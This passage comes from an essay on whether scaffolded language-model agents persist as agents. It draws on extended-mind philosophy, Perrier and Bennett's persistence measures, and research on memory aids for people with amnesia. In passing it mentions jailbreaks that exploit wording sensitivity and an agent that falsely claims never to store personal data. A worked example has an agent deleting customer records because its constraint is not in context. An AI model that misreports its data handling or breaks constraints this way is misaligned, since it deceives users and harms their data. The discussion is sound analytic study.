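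McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, doubt that a trustee can or should be so transparent. Interpreting someone who hardly speaks takes judgement, and some people would rather have help from a friend with opinions. They propose instead to protect the person from domination, so that nobody has the power to commit her to a decision without being accountable to her own outlook. The trustee has to justify the decision publicly in terms of that outlook, and the person must have a chance to contest it. She must also be asked from time to time whether she still wants this trustee, and she can refuse the trustee without giving a reason. These safeguards would expose the daughter's omission if someone showed her mother the full plan.

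Several parties also handle an agent's goal between the user's request and the last session. If an engineer changes the feature list, the agent will pursue the new version just as steadily. It isn't clear that a model has an outlook of its own that the scaffold could support or undermine, so the goal that needs protecting is usually the user's. McCarthy and Howard's test would then be whether the user can read the feature list and object to it.

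Anderson's 2013 web page *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy* separates the "legislative" side of autonomy from the executive side, the ability to carry out the intentions one has chosen. Scaffolding can strengthen the executive side. A model and its scaffold could be very good at carrying out intentions without having chosen any of them, and their persistence would then be real but would serve somebody else's goal.

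### Coupled, embedded or scaffolded

In *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010), a volume of responses to Clark and Chalmers, Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a process is not the same as being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as a room warms up and so controls the heating, but the room does not bend. Likewise, Otto's notebook and his thinking affect each other, but it doesn't follow that any thinking takes place on the paper. On this view, a progress file would be something the model uses, and the website example would show only that the model needs it.

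Clark replies that the notebook need only play the right part in a larger system that thinks. Coupling was never meant to make the notebook itself think, and no single neuron thinks either. This seems a fair reply, but it moves the dispute to what the right part is. Adams and Aizawa also argue about this, holding that cognition involves states with meaning in their own right, whereas ink on a page means something only because people have agreed on how to read it.

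That argument would exclude the progress file, but it is risky for anyone who wants to locate agency in the model. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and philosophers disagree about whether anything inside them has meaning in its own right. If nothing does, the weights also fail Adams and Aizawa's requirement, and agency can't be located in either the weights or the file.

Robert Rupert objects that the extended mind is an unnecessary hypothesis. In his view, everything about Otto makes sense if his thinking is *embedded*, meaning it happens inside him but depends heavily on his surroundings. Rupert adds that human memory has detailed characteristics that notebooks lack. For instance, people remember a word better if they came up with it themselves, while a notebook preserves all its entries equally well. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, who thinks extended cognition is ultimately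 defensible, concedes that its supporters bear the burden of proof against the embedded view.

Models and their files also differ. A model's performance declines as its context window fills, while a file on disk stays the same however many others are stored beside it. Engineers also change scaffolds often. Clark and Chalmers argued that it was redundant to mention the notebook in every explanation of Otto's behaviour because it was always there, but an engineer comparing two scaffolds has to mention them. The simplicity argument therefore favours Rupert during development. It favours Clark and Chalmers again once a company sells a fixed combination, since a customer who wants to know whether the website will be finished has little reason to consider the model separately.

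The parity principle also has a more cautious version, which fits agents rather well. In Clark's 2008 wording, which Wheeler quotes, the relevant part of the world belongs to the cognitive process "for that time". A progress file might then be part of the agent's thinking while a session is using it. It would remain open whether the file is part of any cognitive process when no session is running.

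Sterelny (2010), in *Minds*, accepts that the extended-mind picture isn't false but thinks another is more useful. Animals change their surroundings to suit themselves, and people do so partly by making tools and stores of information that help them think. Aids of this kind differ in how reliable they are, how closely they fit a particular user, and whether one person or many rely on them. Otto's notebook is at the extreme on all three, and Sterelny treats such cases as the limit of a much broader kind of support. ("Scaffolding" in his sense includes anything in the surroundings that supports thought, and not only software around a model.)

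A progress file is reliable and usually serves one agent, but it fits the agent less closely than Otto's notebook fits Otto, because the file suits the project and the model has not adjusted to this particular file. Much of what the agent depends on is even less like the notebook. To finish the website, it needs a programming language, a browser and public documentation, which a great many people built and share, but hardly anyone would call the whole web part of the agent. Sterelny's view handles this easily, because it requires no line between aids inside the agent and aids outside it. However, it gives no definite answer about what persists, and replaces that question with one about how much each kind of support contributes.

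Greenwood, in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, answers that Sterelny concentrates too much on physical resources that one generation hands down to the next. She argues that the most important resources are those that build brains, and that in emotional development a child gets them through one-to-one interaction with another person, in which each affects the other. The nearest counterpart for a model is training, which produces its ability to understand a progress file, while the scaffold only supplies the file.

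## The view that scaffolding imitates persistence without producing a lasting agent

On the first two views, something persists when an agent finishes the chat website over three sessions, though the views differ on what it is. On a third view, there is only a series of separate model calls, and the notes passed between them make the series look like one agent with a lasting goal.

Perrier and Bennett come close to this view in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025). They accept that language-model agents are useful and can convincingly simulate agency. But they think these agents lack the stable identity that people, companies and older kinds of software have, and that scaffolding reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

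### Four conditions and four defects

Before asking whether a system plans or pursues goals, Perrier and Bennett want to know whether there is a particular thing there to do so. They set four conditions:

- *Identifiability*: an observer can tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents.
- *Continuity*: it remains the same agent from moment to moment during a run, although it can adapt.
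- *Persistence*: it remains the same agent from one run to the next, and small disturbances don't radically alter it.
- *Consistency*: its descriptions, aims and actions don't contradict one another.

"Persistence" in this list means staying the same agent, not continuing to pursue a goal. Someone who gives up on a passport application is still the same person, and a relay team keeps the same goal when the runner changes.

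Perrier and Bennett then describe four features of language models that make these conditions hard to meet. One is statelessness, which threatens continuity and sameness across runs. A scaffold can reload earlier commitments, but they argue that memory is "just another form of context", so whoever selects or shortens the stored text determines what the agent seems to remember. Identifiability is also a problem, because when two apparent agents use the same model and their memory stores partly overlap, it is unclear whether they are separate agents or two views of one system.

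Randomness can make a model contradict itself when someone repeats a question. Perrier and Bennett doubt that there was ever an agent beyond the model's random output if the same prompts and scaffold lead to quite different outputs. This seems too hasty, because randomness is a problem for a lasting goal only when it changes what the agent is working toward. Two runs of the website agent might write the sign-in page differently and both finish it.

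Sensitivity to wording is more serious because it can change the goal itself. Small differences in phrasing can lead to very different behaviour, which is how some "jailbreaks" get round a model's safeguards. Earlier instructions can also lose influence as the text gets longer. A scaffold may add to the problem, because it rewords the goal each time it summarises old history to save space.

The last defect is dependence on language. A model gets information about its surroundings only as text, so ambiguous or hostile wording can change how it interprets its situation. This blurs the boundary between the agent and its environment. Perrier and Bennett compare this problem to that of AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that seemed optimal in a certain sense until Leike and Hutter showed that its performance depended on the choice of universal Turing machine, roughly the language in which it describes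 its world.

Tools and planning modules help with some of this. Tool calls must follow a fixed format and leave a log that people can audit, but the model can still request the wrong tool, and one contradictory step can ruin a plan. Perrier and Bennett conjecture that more stability always means less versatility, so removing the defects would also remove what makes the models useful. They offer no measurements to support this and concede that how far the defects undermine agency is largely an empirical question.

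### Commitments that are never active together

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) makes part of the complaint measurable. It treats an agent's identity as a set of ingredients, such as its name, role, goal and safety constraints, and ties each one to a condition that software can check. An ingredient is *active* at a given step if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. For example, a privacy rule in a memory store is active only once the scaffold has loaded it into the context.

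They then define two conditions over a short stretch of steps, called a window. The ingredients *occur* in the window if each is active at some step, and they are *co-instantiated* if all are active together in at least one step. Asking an agent for its role and later for its constraints tests only occurrence, so an agent could pass and still ignore one of them when it acts.

Suppose an identity $g$ has ingredients $g_1, \ldots, g_k$, and $T$ is the set of windows that an evaluator examines. The two persistence scores are

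$$P_{\text{weak}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[\text{Occur}(g,t)], \qquad P_{\text{strong}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[\text{CoInst}(g,t)]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true of that window and 0 otherwise. Each score is therefore the share of windows that pass. The strong score can never be higher than the weak one, because if the ingredients are active together in a window, each of them also occurs in it.

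Imagine that the website agent has the goal "add saved conversations" and the constraint "never delete customer data". Its scaffold keeps both in a store and loads only the note that best matches the current step. Over eight steps, divided into four windows of two, it might load the following:

| Window | First step | Second step | Do both occur? | Are both active together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
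| 1 | Goal | Constraint | Yes | No |
| 2 | Goal | Constraint | Yes | No |
| 3 | Goal | Goal | No | No |
| 4 | Constraint | Goal | Yes | No |

Here $P_{\text{weak}} = 3/4$ and $P_{\text{strong}} = 0$. The agent can state the goal or the constraint whenever the scaffold loads it. But at the first step, nothing in its context forbids it from clearing out an old table of customer records to make room for the new feature. Perrier and Bennett prove the general point with two ingredients that strictly alternate, which gives $P_{\text{weak}} = 1$ and $P_{\text{strong}} = 0$.

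A fairly simple remedy is to keep the constraint in the context at every step, which would raise both scores in this example to 1. Perrier and Bennett recommend pinning text in this way, or blocking any action until the required constraints are active. Loading long documents can make things worse, since they may push the pinned text out of the context window. If the scaffold can never hold all $k$ ingredients at once, the strong score is always 0.

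These results support the third view less than they seem to. An agent with a good scaffold can get a perfect strong score, although a badly designed scaffold produces an agent whose commitments are never in context together. The website agent would probably do well in a short session, because its progress file and standing instructions would be in the same context.

A perfect score doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Co-instantiation requires only one suitable step in the window, which may not be the step where the agent deletes the data. An evaluator could shrink each window to a single step and examine only the steps where the agent makes a decision, but then occurrence and co-instantiation are the same, so the two scores are equal. Agents can also ignore a constraint that is in their context. Perrier and Bennett don't measure real agents, so it is still unknown whether a high score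 on the strong measure predicts safer behaviour.

### The objection from amnesia

People with dense amnesia seem to fail the same tests. Suppose the woman renewing her passport has written the errand on one page of her notebook and, on another, that she can't afford the express service. She might read both pages that morning and still not have both facts in mind together when she gets to the post office. Her strong score for these two commitments would be 0, but nobody would conclude that she was not a lasting agent. If a goal that survives only in outside records is an imitation of persistence, then her goal of renewing the passport is one too.

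Denying agency to such people would have practical consequences. Craver and Rosenbaum (2018), in *Consent without memory*, ask whether someone with episodic amnesia can consent to take part in an experiment, and what, if anything, episodic memory contributes to the ability to consent. (Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own life, as opposed to general knowledge.)

K.C. is a good test because he had no episodic memory at all, though his executive function survived his motorcycle accident. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing tomorrow, he didn't know, and he called his state of mind "blank". But Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, report that he understood that people can change the future and can't change the past. He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order, and four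 of the five he misplaced were unknown to him. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure.

Craver and colleagues also describe how K.C. valued future rewards. Most people *discount* them, so someone might prefer 60 dollars today to 100 dollars in several years. K.C.'s choices were well within the range of 18 comparison subjects for rewards of 100 and 2,000 dollars over delays of up to ten years. He did not discount very steeply, as he should have if he were trapped in the present, or always choose the larger sum, as he should have if time meant nothing to him. Three people with less severe amnesia also chose much as their comparison groups did.

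Another test used the Allais paradox, in which people change their preference between two gambles when one option becomes nearly certain, contrary to the axioms of decision theory. One explanation is that they expect to regret turning down a sure thing. K.C. showed the effect as much as anyone else, which suggests he was sensitive to future regret, if this explanation is right. The paradox is also a problem for a strict consistency condition, since healthy people would fail that condition too.

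These experiments show that K.C. cared about his future, but not that he could pursue a goal over time. Each choice takes a few moments and fits in working memory, and he could prefer a larger reward to be paid next year without later remembering that he had chosen it. A language model could answer the same questions in a single call.

Other findings show what memory adds. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* summarises an experiment in which healthy people became more patient when they imagined how they would spend a future reward, but amnesic people did not. In a gambling task described in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, never learned to prefer the better decks of cards,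 even with no delay between choices. *Subjective Time in Dementia* links memory loss in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment to steeper discounting of future rewards, though Alzheimer's disease damages much more than memory.

People with amnesia also make moral judgements, the subject of *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* by Craver, Keven and colleagues (2016). These judgements seem to vary with the condition. Some people with damage confined to the hippocampus reject all harmful actions, even for a greater good. By contrast, *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* reports that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often due to heavy drinking, judged the actions in moral dilemmas less wrong than healthy people did and gave less mature reasons. Those who reported more delinquency before the illness tended to reason less well, so attitudes from before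 the illness may matter as well as memory loss.

### What fixed weights have in common with a person

Perrier and Bennett can reply to the objection from amnesia, because they hold that a body and a unified mind anchor a human being's identity and that a person persists however anyone describes him. K.C. would still be the same person if he lost all his notebooks. People with amnesia keep a body, skills, habits and lasting concerns, and a model's fixed weights resemble some of these much more than others.

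A model has nothing like a human body. The woman with the passport still exists between alarms and may get hungry or notice that it's raining, while a model does nothing between calls. Her body explains why she is a lasting agent, but it doesn't store the errand, so it doesn't explain how that goal lasts.

A model's weights are most like a person's old skills and general knowledge. The model keeps what it learned in training, much as K.C. kept much of what he knew before his accident. Perrier and Bennett accept that weights retain information, but object that researchers can't say exactly where a given memory is stored and that the information retrieved is sometimes wrong. Both objections apply to people too. Nobody could point to the place in K.C.'s brain that stored his graduation from high school, and he consistently underestimated his age by about ten years.

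Habits are a clearer difference, since fixed weights can't acquire new ones. K.C. also acquired some new self-knowledge. He had been a bit of a daredevil before the accident and was calm afterwards, and when asked to describe himself, he correctly said he was calm. A model's weights would need more training to reflect any change in how it behaves. The ability to tell a coherent story doesn't separate the two cases. Keven, Kurczek and colleagues (2018), in *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, find that people keep it without episodic memory, and language models tell such stories easily, even about rules they aren't following. Perrier and Bennett give the example of an agent that claims never to store personal data while its scaffold is writing the conversation to disk.

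Language models only partly resemble people with amnesia in having lasting concerns. Training gives a model general tendencies that appear in many contexts, such as trying to help whoever is asking. But these tendencies don't include an interest in finishing one particular website, and new instructions can make the same model play a character with different concerns. An interviewer could hardly change what K.C. cared about by rewording a question. Researchers can test how much a model's concerns change when its prompt is reworded, and the results may differ between models.

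The reply therefore gives good reasons to think that K.C. was a lasting agent and that a set of weights is at best a poor one. It doesn't show that the woman's errand persists in a different way from the website project, since both depend on outside records. Perrier and Bennett also allow that a corporation can keep its identity through stable legal practices, although it has no body. A company can work towards a goal for decades after everyone who set the goal has left, because its files and rules remain. If that is real persistence, a language-model agent could have it too, provided its operators kept the model, the records and the rules for using them stable enough.

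## Whether memory aids let people with amnesia keep pursuing goals

In the story, the woman renewing her passport finishes her errand because she hears the alarm, opens the notebook and believes what she reads. Researchers have tested, mostly with pagers and phones, whether people with damaged memories manage this in real life. The trials mostly recruited people with a mix of memory, planning and attention problems after a head injury or stroke. They didn't single out people with dense amnesia, and the best evidence about that group still comes from individual case histories.

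### The paging trials

The most thoroughly studied aid is NeuroPage, a pager that beeps or vibrates and shows a short message at a set time. Wilson, Evans and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage*, tried it with 15 people who had serious everyday memory problems, some because of poor memory and others because frontal lobe damage had affected their planning. Each person spent a period without the pager, then a period with it, then another without it (an ABA design). Because some of each person's target tasks were easier than others, the researchers compared the odds of success on each task before and during paging, then averaged the improvement. All 15 people did significantly better with the pager than before it.

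There was no comparison group, though, to rule out that some of them were getting better anyway. A larger trial, published in 2001, dealt with this by randomly assigning 143 people, aged 8 to 83, to two groups. After a two-week baseline, one group had the pager for seven weeks while the other waited, and then they swapped. At baseline, 7 weeks and 14 weeks, the researchers measured participants' success in carrying out everyday tasks such as washing, taking medication or keeping an appointment. More than 80% of those who completed the trial did significantly better with the pager than at baseline. That figure excludes people who dropped out, and those who found the pager useless may have been more likely to drop out.

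*A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) gives the success rates for the 63 participants with traumatic brain injury (damage from a blow to the head). Each had chosen the tasks they wanted reminders for.

| Group | Baseline | End of first seven weeks | End of second seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47% | 72% (with pager) | 67% (pager returned) |
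| Waiting list first | 48% | 49% (still waiting) | 74% (with pager) |

The waiting group hardly changed before it received pagers, so natural recovery explains little of the improvement. The pager raised success by about 25 percentage points in both groups, but people with pagers still missed more than a quarter of the tasks they had chosen.

Other people programmed the reminders, so users had very little to learn. The paging service did three of the five jobs that persistence involves, namely recording, retrieving and prompting. The users did the other two, choosing the goals beforehand and acting on the messages. The trials therefore give good evidence that people with damaged memories can carry out their own intentions when prompted, but they didn't test whether those people could have set up the prompts themselves.

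The tasks were also short. Taking a tablet takes a minute, whereas the passport errand has three stages, each of which depends on the one before. A pager can prompt each stage only if someone has divided up the errand in advance, and it can't detect whether the previous stage succeeded. If the doctor is ill on Tuesday, the pager will still prompt the woman to go to the post office on Wednesday, even though her form is unsigned.

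### What remains after the pager is gone

The group that had the pager first kept about four-fifths of its improvement after returning it. If the pager worked only by doing what a damaged memory can't, the improvement should have disappeared when the messages stopped.

Fish, Manly and colleagues (2008), in *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning*, compared these participants with 36 stroke patients from the same trial. The pager helped both groups. After it was taken away, the people with traumatic injuries as a group kept their gains, while the stroke group returned to baseline. The stroke group was older, had been injured more recently and had poorer executive function. Any of these differences could explain the result, because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. But within the traumatic injury group, people with poorer executive function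 were also less likely to keep their gains, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences.

Fish and colleagues suggest that using the pager temporarily can establish a routine that then sustains itself, and that poor executive function can prevent this. For example, someone who is reminded to take tablets at eight every morning for seven weeks may start taking them with breakfast even without a message. This is plausible, but only recurring tasks can become routines, so it would apply far better to medication than to passports. A language model's weights are fixed, so it would always behave like the stroke group.

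### From pagers to phones

In all of these comparisons, people may have done better simply because they were getting regular messages from someone. Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with Multiple Sclerosis*, tested this with 38 people who had multiple sclerosis and reported memory problems. Each person received NeuroPage reminders for two months, nearly always by text to a mobile phone, and texts about things like news and sport for another two months. By default, the two sets of texts came at the same times and equally often.

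The main result was null. Participants rated how often they had 28 kinds of everyday memory failure, and their ratings were almost identical with and without reminders. Their relatives noticed no difference either. But participants also kept diaries of the tasks they had asked for help with, and these showed that they forgot 9% of the tasks with reminders and 31% without. They were also less distressed with reminders.

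Goodwin and colleagues think the reminders helped people with specific tasks but not with remembering in general. That seems right, since a text reminding someone to take their tablets can hardly help them remember where they left their glasses. But the diary result is weaker evidence than the null result, because it was a secondary measure, the participants knew which texts they were getting, and they recorded their own lapses.

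Other trials of electronic prompts report gains of a similar size. *A Systematic review and meta-analysis on prospective memory rehabilitation in adults* (Soda, Bartucca and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that displayed reminders on people's televisions at home. Those people completed 72% of daily tasks with the system and 43% without it. *AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) summarises an earlier meta-analysis of studies with 147 participants, which found that prompting technology beat usual care or a paper diary by 1.27 standard deviations, a very large effect. *Preserving Prospective Memory in Daily Life* (Jones and Benge, 2021) reviews 73 studies of various memory treatments and also favours electronic aids for adults with brain injuries.

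Soda and colleagues' own meta-analysis is less encouraging. They pooled ten randomised trials with 477 participants and found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, which fell to about 0.35 after they adjusted for the likelihood that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They expect the true effect in a new trial to be anywhere from slightly harmful to very large. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because the ten trials included computer exercises and virtual reality as well as reminders, and there were too few trials to compare the methods. Only half of the 14 randomised trials in the wider review followed people up, for a year at most. A trial of handheld computers found no evidence at an eight-week follow-up that the benefit had lasted.

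The largest recent trial of a reminder app found no clear evidence that it helped people take their medicine. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”*, gave about half of 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment a tablet with reminders for medication and appointments, and followed everyone for 18 months. Nurses counted leftover pills to check whether people had taken two regular medicines as prescribed. At the end, 47% of the app group and 39% of the comparison group had done so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The app group scored slightly higher on quality of life, by 0.75 points on a scale from 13 to 52, but the originally planned analysis found no significant difference in quality of life either.

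This trial doesn't show that reminders are ineffective for people with amnesia. Participants had to be capable of managing their own medication to join. About 40% dropped out, so the final pill counts covered fewer than 300 people. People also skip medicines for reasons that reminders don't address, such as side effects. There is hardly any evidence on dementia itself. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, a 2026 pilot trial of voice assistants, found that people with early dementia or mild impairment reported using more memory strategies after 12 weeks. It cites a 2017 review of assistive technology for memory in dementia, by the medical evidence network Cochrane, that found no studies good enough to include.

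### J.C. and Clive Wearing

The trials counted tasks over weeks, so they do not show whether someone with dense amnesia can pursue goals for years. The most encouraging evidence on that question is the case of J.C., a Cambridge law student left severely amnesic by a brain haemorrhage. *Coping with amnesia* traces his system of aids over a decade. He could not return to law, but he learned to restore furniture, worked for himself and lived alone.

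J.C.'s system combined both kinds of aid. A watch with alarms prompted him through the day, a dictaphone let him record things before he forgot them, and a personal organiser held his plans and a more permanent record. The alarms made up for the organiser's inability to prompt him, while the organiser stored details an alarm couldn't, such as those of a customer's job. He also had to decide what was worth recording and keep revising the system as his life changed, which he could do because his intelligence and executive function had largely survived. His case is exceptional, which is partly why psychologists wrote about him, so it shows what is possible with dense amnesia rather than what is usual.

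Clive Wearing's diary shows how a written memory aid can fail. A viral brain infection in 1985 left Wearing, an accomplished British musician, unable to remember anything for more than a few minutes, and often for much less. He wrote in the diary over and over that he was now truly awake for the first time, noting the time beside each entry. Then he would find the previous entry, which made the same claim about an earlier time, and cross it out as untrue. He recognised the handwriting as his own but did not accept that he had been conscious when he wrote it.

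Wearing wrote in the diary constantly without needing reminders, and he could read it. But it contained hardly anything he could act on, because he recorded that he had woken up, not what he meant to do next. He also distrusted it, which is less irrational than it looks. He vividly felt that he had just woken up and remembered no earlier moment, so an entry from ten minutes before contradicted the best evidence he had.

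A pager might have worked better for Wearing than a notebook, at least for simple tasks. Someone in his position could follow the instruction "Go to lunch" without believing that he had been awake earlier. A tick beside "lunch" implies that he was awake earlier, so he would probably have crossed it out. Trust in the record therefore matters most for the last of the five jobs, checking whether a goal has been met. Someone who can't accept his own ticks may do each step when prompted but will have no reason to think that he has already done it.

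Memory loss alone doesn't explain the difference between the two men. Wearing's illness damaged more of his brain than J.C.'s haemorrhage did, and probably affected his judgement as well as his memory. Like Wearing, J.C. couldn't remember writing his notes, but he understood that he didn't recognise them because his memory was impaired.

### Learning to use a notebook

Most people with severe memory loss need training before they can use a notebook as J.C. used his. Training memory itself doesn't seem to be an alternative. *Memory rehabilitation* reports little evidence that repetitive exercises, such as learning lists of words, restore lost memory, and what people learn from them rarely carries over to daily life. Clinicians therefore concentrate on aids and on teaching people the few things they must know to use them.

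McKay Moore Sohlberg and Catherine Mateer, the psychologists who trained the 19-year-old with the notebook, divided the work into three stages:

1. In *acquisition*, the patient learns what each section of the notebook is for, by answering the same questions about it again and again.
2. In *application*, the patient practises in made-up situations. The therapist might announce an appointment, for instance, and the patient has to choose the calendar section and write it down.
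3. In *adaptation*, the patient uses the notebook outside the clinic, where no one has arranged the situation in advance.

Training people with amnesia to use a notebook relies on implicit memory, which works without conscious recollection and often survives amnesia. A patient may remember none of the training sessions and still reach for the notebook when someone mentions a date.

When people with amnesia guess wrongly, they forget the correction, unlike most people, but may keep giving the wrong answer because implicit memory makes it easier to give again. Therapists therefore use *errorless learning*, preventing mistakes during training, often by telling patients the answer before they can guess. A related method, *vanishing cues*, starts with as much of the answer as the patient needs and takes a little away on each trial. When Elizabeth Glisky and colleagues taught patients computer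 terms this way, they showed a definition with part of the word, each time giving one letter fewer than the patient had needed before.

Skills learned like this tend to be narrow. *Memory rehabilitation* reports promising results on the trained tasks but little transfer to others. Baldwin and Powell (2014), in *Google Calendar*, describe R.R., a woman with moderate to severe memory impairment who learned to use a smartphone calendar. Eighteen months later she was still using it about as successfully as right after training, and had extended it to everyday activities she hadn't been trained on. But when researchers gave her a different phone without training her on it, she completed fewer tasks. Even if both phones held the same information, she had learned a routine for getting at it on only one of them.

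### Why people stop using aids

Many people who could benefit from an aid refuse it or give it up. Jamieson and colleagues cite a survey of 81 people with brain injuries in which 79% used paper calendars but only 38% used their phones for reminders. They list obstacles that include trouble learning the device, forgetting to use it, losing motivation and a lack of support from carers.

Learning the app may be the smallest of these. In Jamieson and colleagues' own pilot trial, 21 people with brain injuries watched a half-hour tutorial about one of two reminder apps, and 19 of them could then set reminders accurately, some with extra guidance. All 19 stayed until the end, but about a quarter of them went at least one week of the three-week follow-up without using the app, although the trial asked them to use it only once a week. Eight other people joined the trial but never attended the session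 where they would have received an app.

In earlier research that Baldwin and Powell summarise, people with brain injuries avoided memory aids that reminded them of the injury or threatened their sense of who they had been before it. How well an aid suited someone's lifestyle predicted its use better than mistaken beliefs about memory or injury-related factors did.

Baldwin and Powell's patient, J.A., was a 43-year-old man with severe memory problems after an assault. He refused diaries, wall calendars and sticky notes because he was convinced people would think less of him. He and his wife helped draw up six requirements for an aid, including that it be discreet, cost nothing extra and involve no handwriting. Only Google Calendar, which sent text messages to the ordinary phone he already had, met all six. Over six weeks of reminders, he forgot fewer appointments, rehabilitation sessions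 and visits to the mosque than in the six weeks before. He got no reminders for three other kinds of forgetting, and two of those stayed the same. His wife knew when the reminders had started, which may have influenced what she recorded, but she would have had little reason to see an improvement only in the tasks with reminders.

### What each kind of aid requires

A notebook and a pager call on many of the same abilities, but a notebook needs more of them, and for longer.

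| Ability | For a notebook (passive store) | For a pager that someone else programs (active reminder) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of one's own forgetting | Writing things down and continuing to look | Agreeing to carry the pager |
| Learning habits | Opening the notebook without a prompt | Keeping the pager nearby |
| Language | Wording entries and understanding them later | Understanding a short message |
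| Trust | Accepting old entries and ticks as true | Accepting an instruction |
| Working memory | Keeping the entry in mind until the task is done | Keeping the message in mind until the task is done |
| Executive function | Choosing the next step and starting it | Breaking off the current activity and starting the task |

An aid can almost entirely replace recollection of past events, so recollection isn't on the list. J.C., for example, ran his own life even though he could recall hardly any of his past.

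A phone alarm is an active reminder once someone has programmed it. Until then, the phone is as passive as a notebook, because its owner has to remember to use it. Jamieson and colleagues note that people with brain injuries often forget to enter reminders or don't realise they need to. ApplTree, the app they designed for such users, therefore displays the question "Do you need to set any reminders?" at intervals and breaks setting one into small steps. Relatives could program the reminders instead, but many people with brain injuries would rather do it themselves, and for them managing their own reminders may be part of the goal.

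People still need some executive function to use either aid, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Baldwin and Powell describe a study in which five people with traumatic brain injuries received reminders by text message. The reminders helped the two with mild to moderate memory problems but not the three with more severe memory problems and executive difficulties. Yet similar messages helped J.A., who had severe problems of both kinds and scored in the lowest 1% on several tests of executive function. His reminders were for events that mattered to him, he had helped to design the arrangement, and his family was around to notice if he was still in his pyjamas ten minutes before someone came to collect him. With so few patients, it is impossible to tell which of these made the difference.

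## Whether prompts, checklists and plans help people who remember a goal but fail to act on it

The woman renewing her passport forgets her errand, and her aids work by reminding her of it. Some people with frontal lobe damage remember an instruction but fail to follow it. Duncan retells two cases in *The central executive component of working memory*, a report from the early 1990s. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on. A patient might say "I must raise my hand!" and make no attempt to do so. The psychologist Alan Baddeley described a man who had scissors and some string and had been told not to cut the string yet. He began cutting at once, and when someone pointed this out he carried on, saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

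These are extreme examples of goal neglect. It isn't obvious how a notebook could help such people, since it would only remind them of a goal they can already state.

### A rule that people could repeat but didn't follow

Researchers had seen goal neglect only now and then, so Duncan's group designed a task that would produce it more often. Pairs of letters or digits flash up side by side on a screen, 13 pairs to a trial, at a rate of one pair every 0.4 seconds. There are three instructions:

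1. Repeat the letters aloud and ignore the digits.
2. Watch only one side, beginning with the side named at the start of the trial.
3. After the tenth pair, look for a plus or a minus sign in the centre. Plus means watch the right side from then on, and minus means watch the left.

Duncan gave the task to 90 adults aged 29 to 47. Most soon learned to do it, but 15 ignored the plus and minus signs throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 could repeat the rule correctly before and after these trials. They also had a written reminder in front of them the whole time, a sheet of paper on the left of the table with the word "MINUS" and another on the right with the word "PLUS".

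Talking about the rule worked better than leaving it on the table. Before the next 12 trials, the experimenter had everyone repeat it. After every trial, half the participants also had to say which sign they had seen, which side they had watched and whether they had got it right. Seven of the 15 soon began to follow the rule and kept to it until the end. In another experiment, with 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone managed the task once the experimenter pointed out each mistake, so even the people who did worst could follow the rule.

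Neglect was much more common after frontal lobe damage. Five of seven patients with head injuries mainly affecting the frontal lobes ignored the signs. Among the 90 healthy adults, neglect was associated with low scores on a test of solving unfamiliar problems with shapes. It was almost certain in people who scored more than one standard deviation below average and never occurred in those who scored more than one above, although few people were at either extreme. The older group's vocabulary scores hardly predicted neglect, which suggests that difficulty understanding the words was not the cause.

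Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, list three conditions that bring on goal neglect: a new task, little feedback about mistakes, and several requirements at once. The order of the requirements may matter too. In one of the earlier experiments, 38 people also had to press a key whenever a dot appeared near the letters. Those told about the dots first missed about three in the opening block, while those told last missed nearly seven. According to *Inattention and task switching performance*, Duncan's explanation is that people build the instructions into a mental model of the task, where the parts compete for limited room. If he is right, a long checklist could make goal neglect worse.

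In all these experiments, people remembered the rule but failed to follow it, much as a language-model agent can break a rule that is still in its context.

### Prompts that carry no information

A prompt that doesn't mention the goal might still help people who remember it. Manly, Hawkins and colleagues (2002), in *Rehabilitation of executive function*, tested this with ten people with brain injuries. In their "Hotel" test, people have 15 minutes to do some of each of five jobs, such as sorting coins. Finishing all five would take more than an hour, so people have to remember to switch. Without help, the patients did worse than healthy people matched for age and IQ, often because they stuck with one job for too long. With occasional tones meant to interrupt them and make them consider their overall goal, they improved significantly and no longer differed significantly from the healthy group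 on important measures. With only ten patients, though, a sizeable remaining difference could have gone undetected.

Fish, Evans and colleagues (2007), in *Rehabilitation of executive dysfunction following brain injury*, tested the idea in everyday life. Twenty people with brain injuries had to ring a voicemail service at four set times a day for ten days. In brief training beforehand, they learned to respond to the word "STOP!" by pausing and going over what they meant to do. On five of the ten days, chosen at random, they received eight texts containing only that word. No text arrived within an hour of a call, so none could work as an alarm. On the days with texts, people still made more calls and made them closer to the right time. Since each person had days with and without texts, differences between people can't explain the result.

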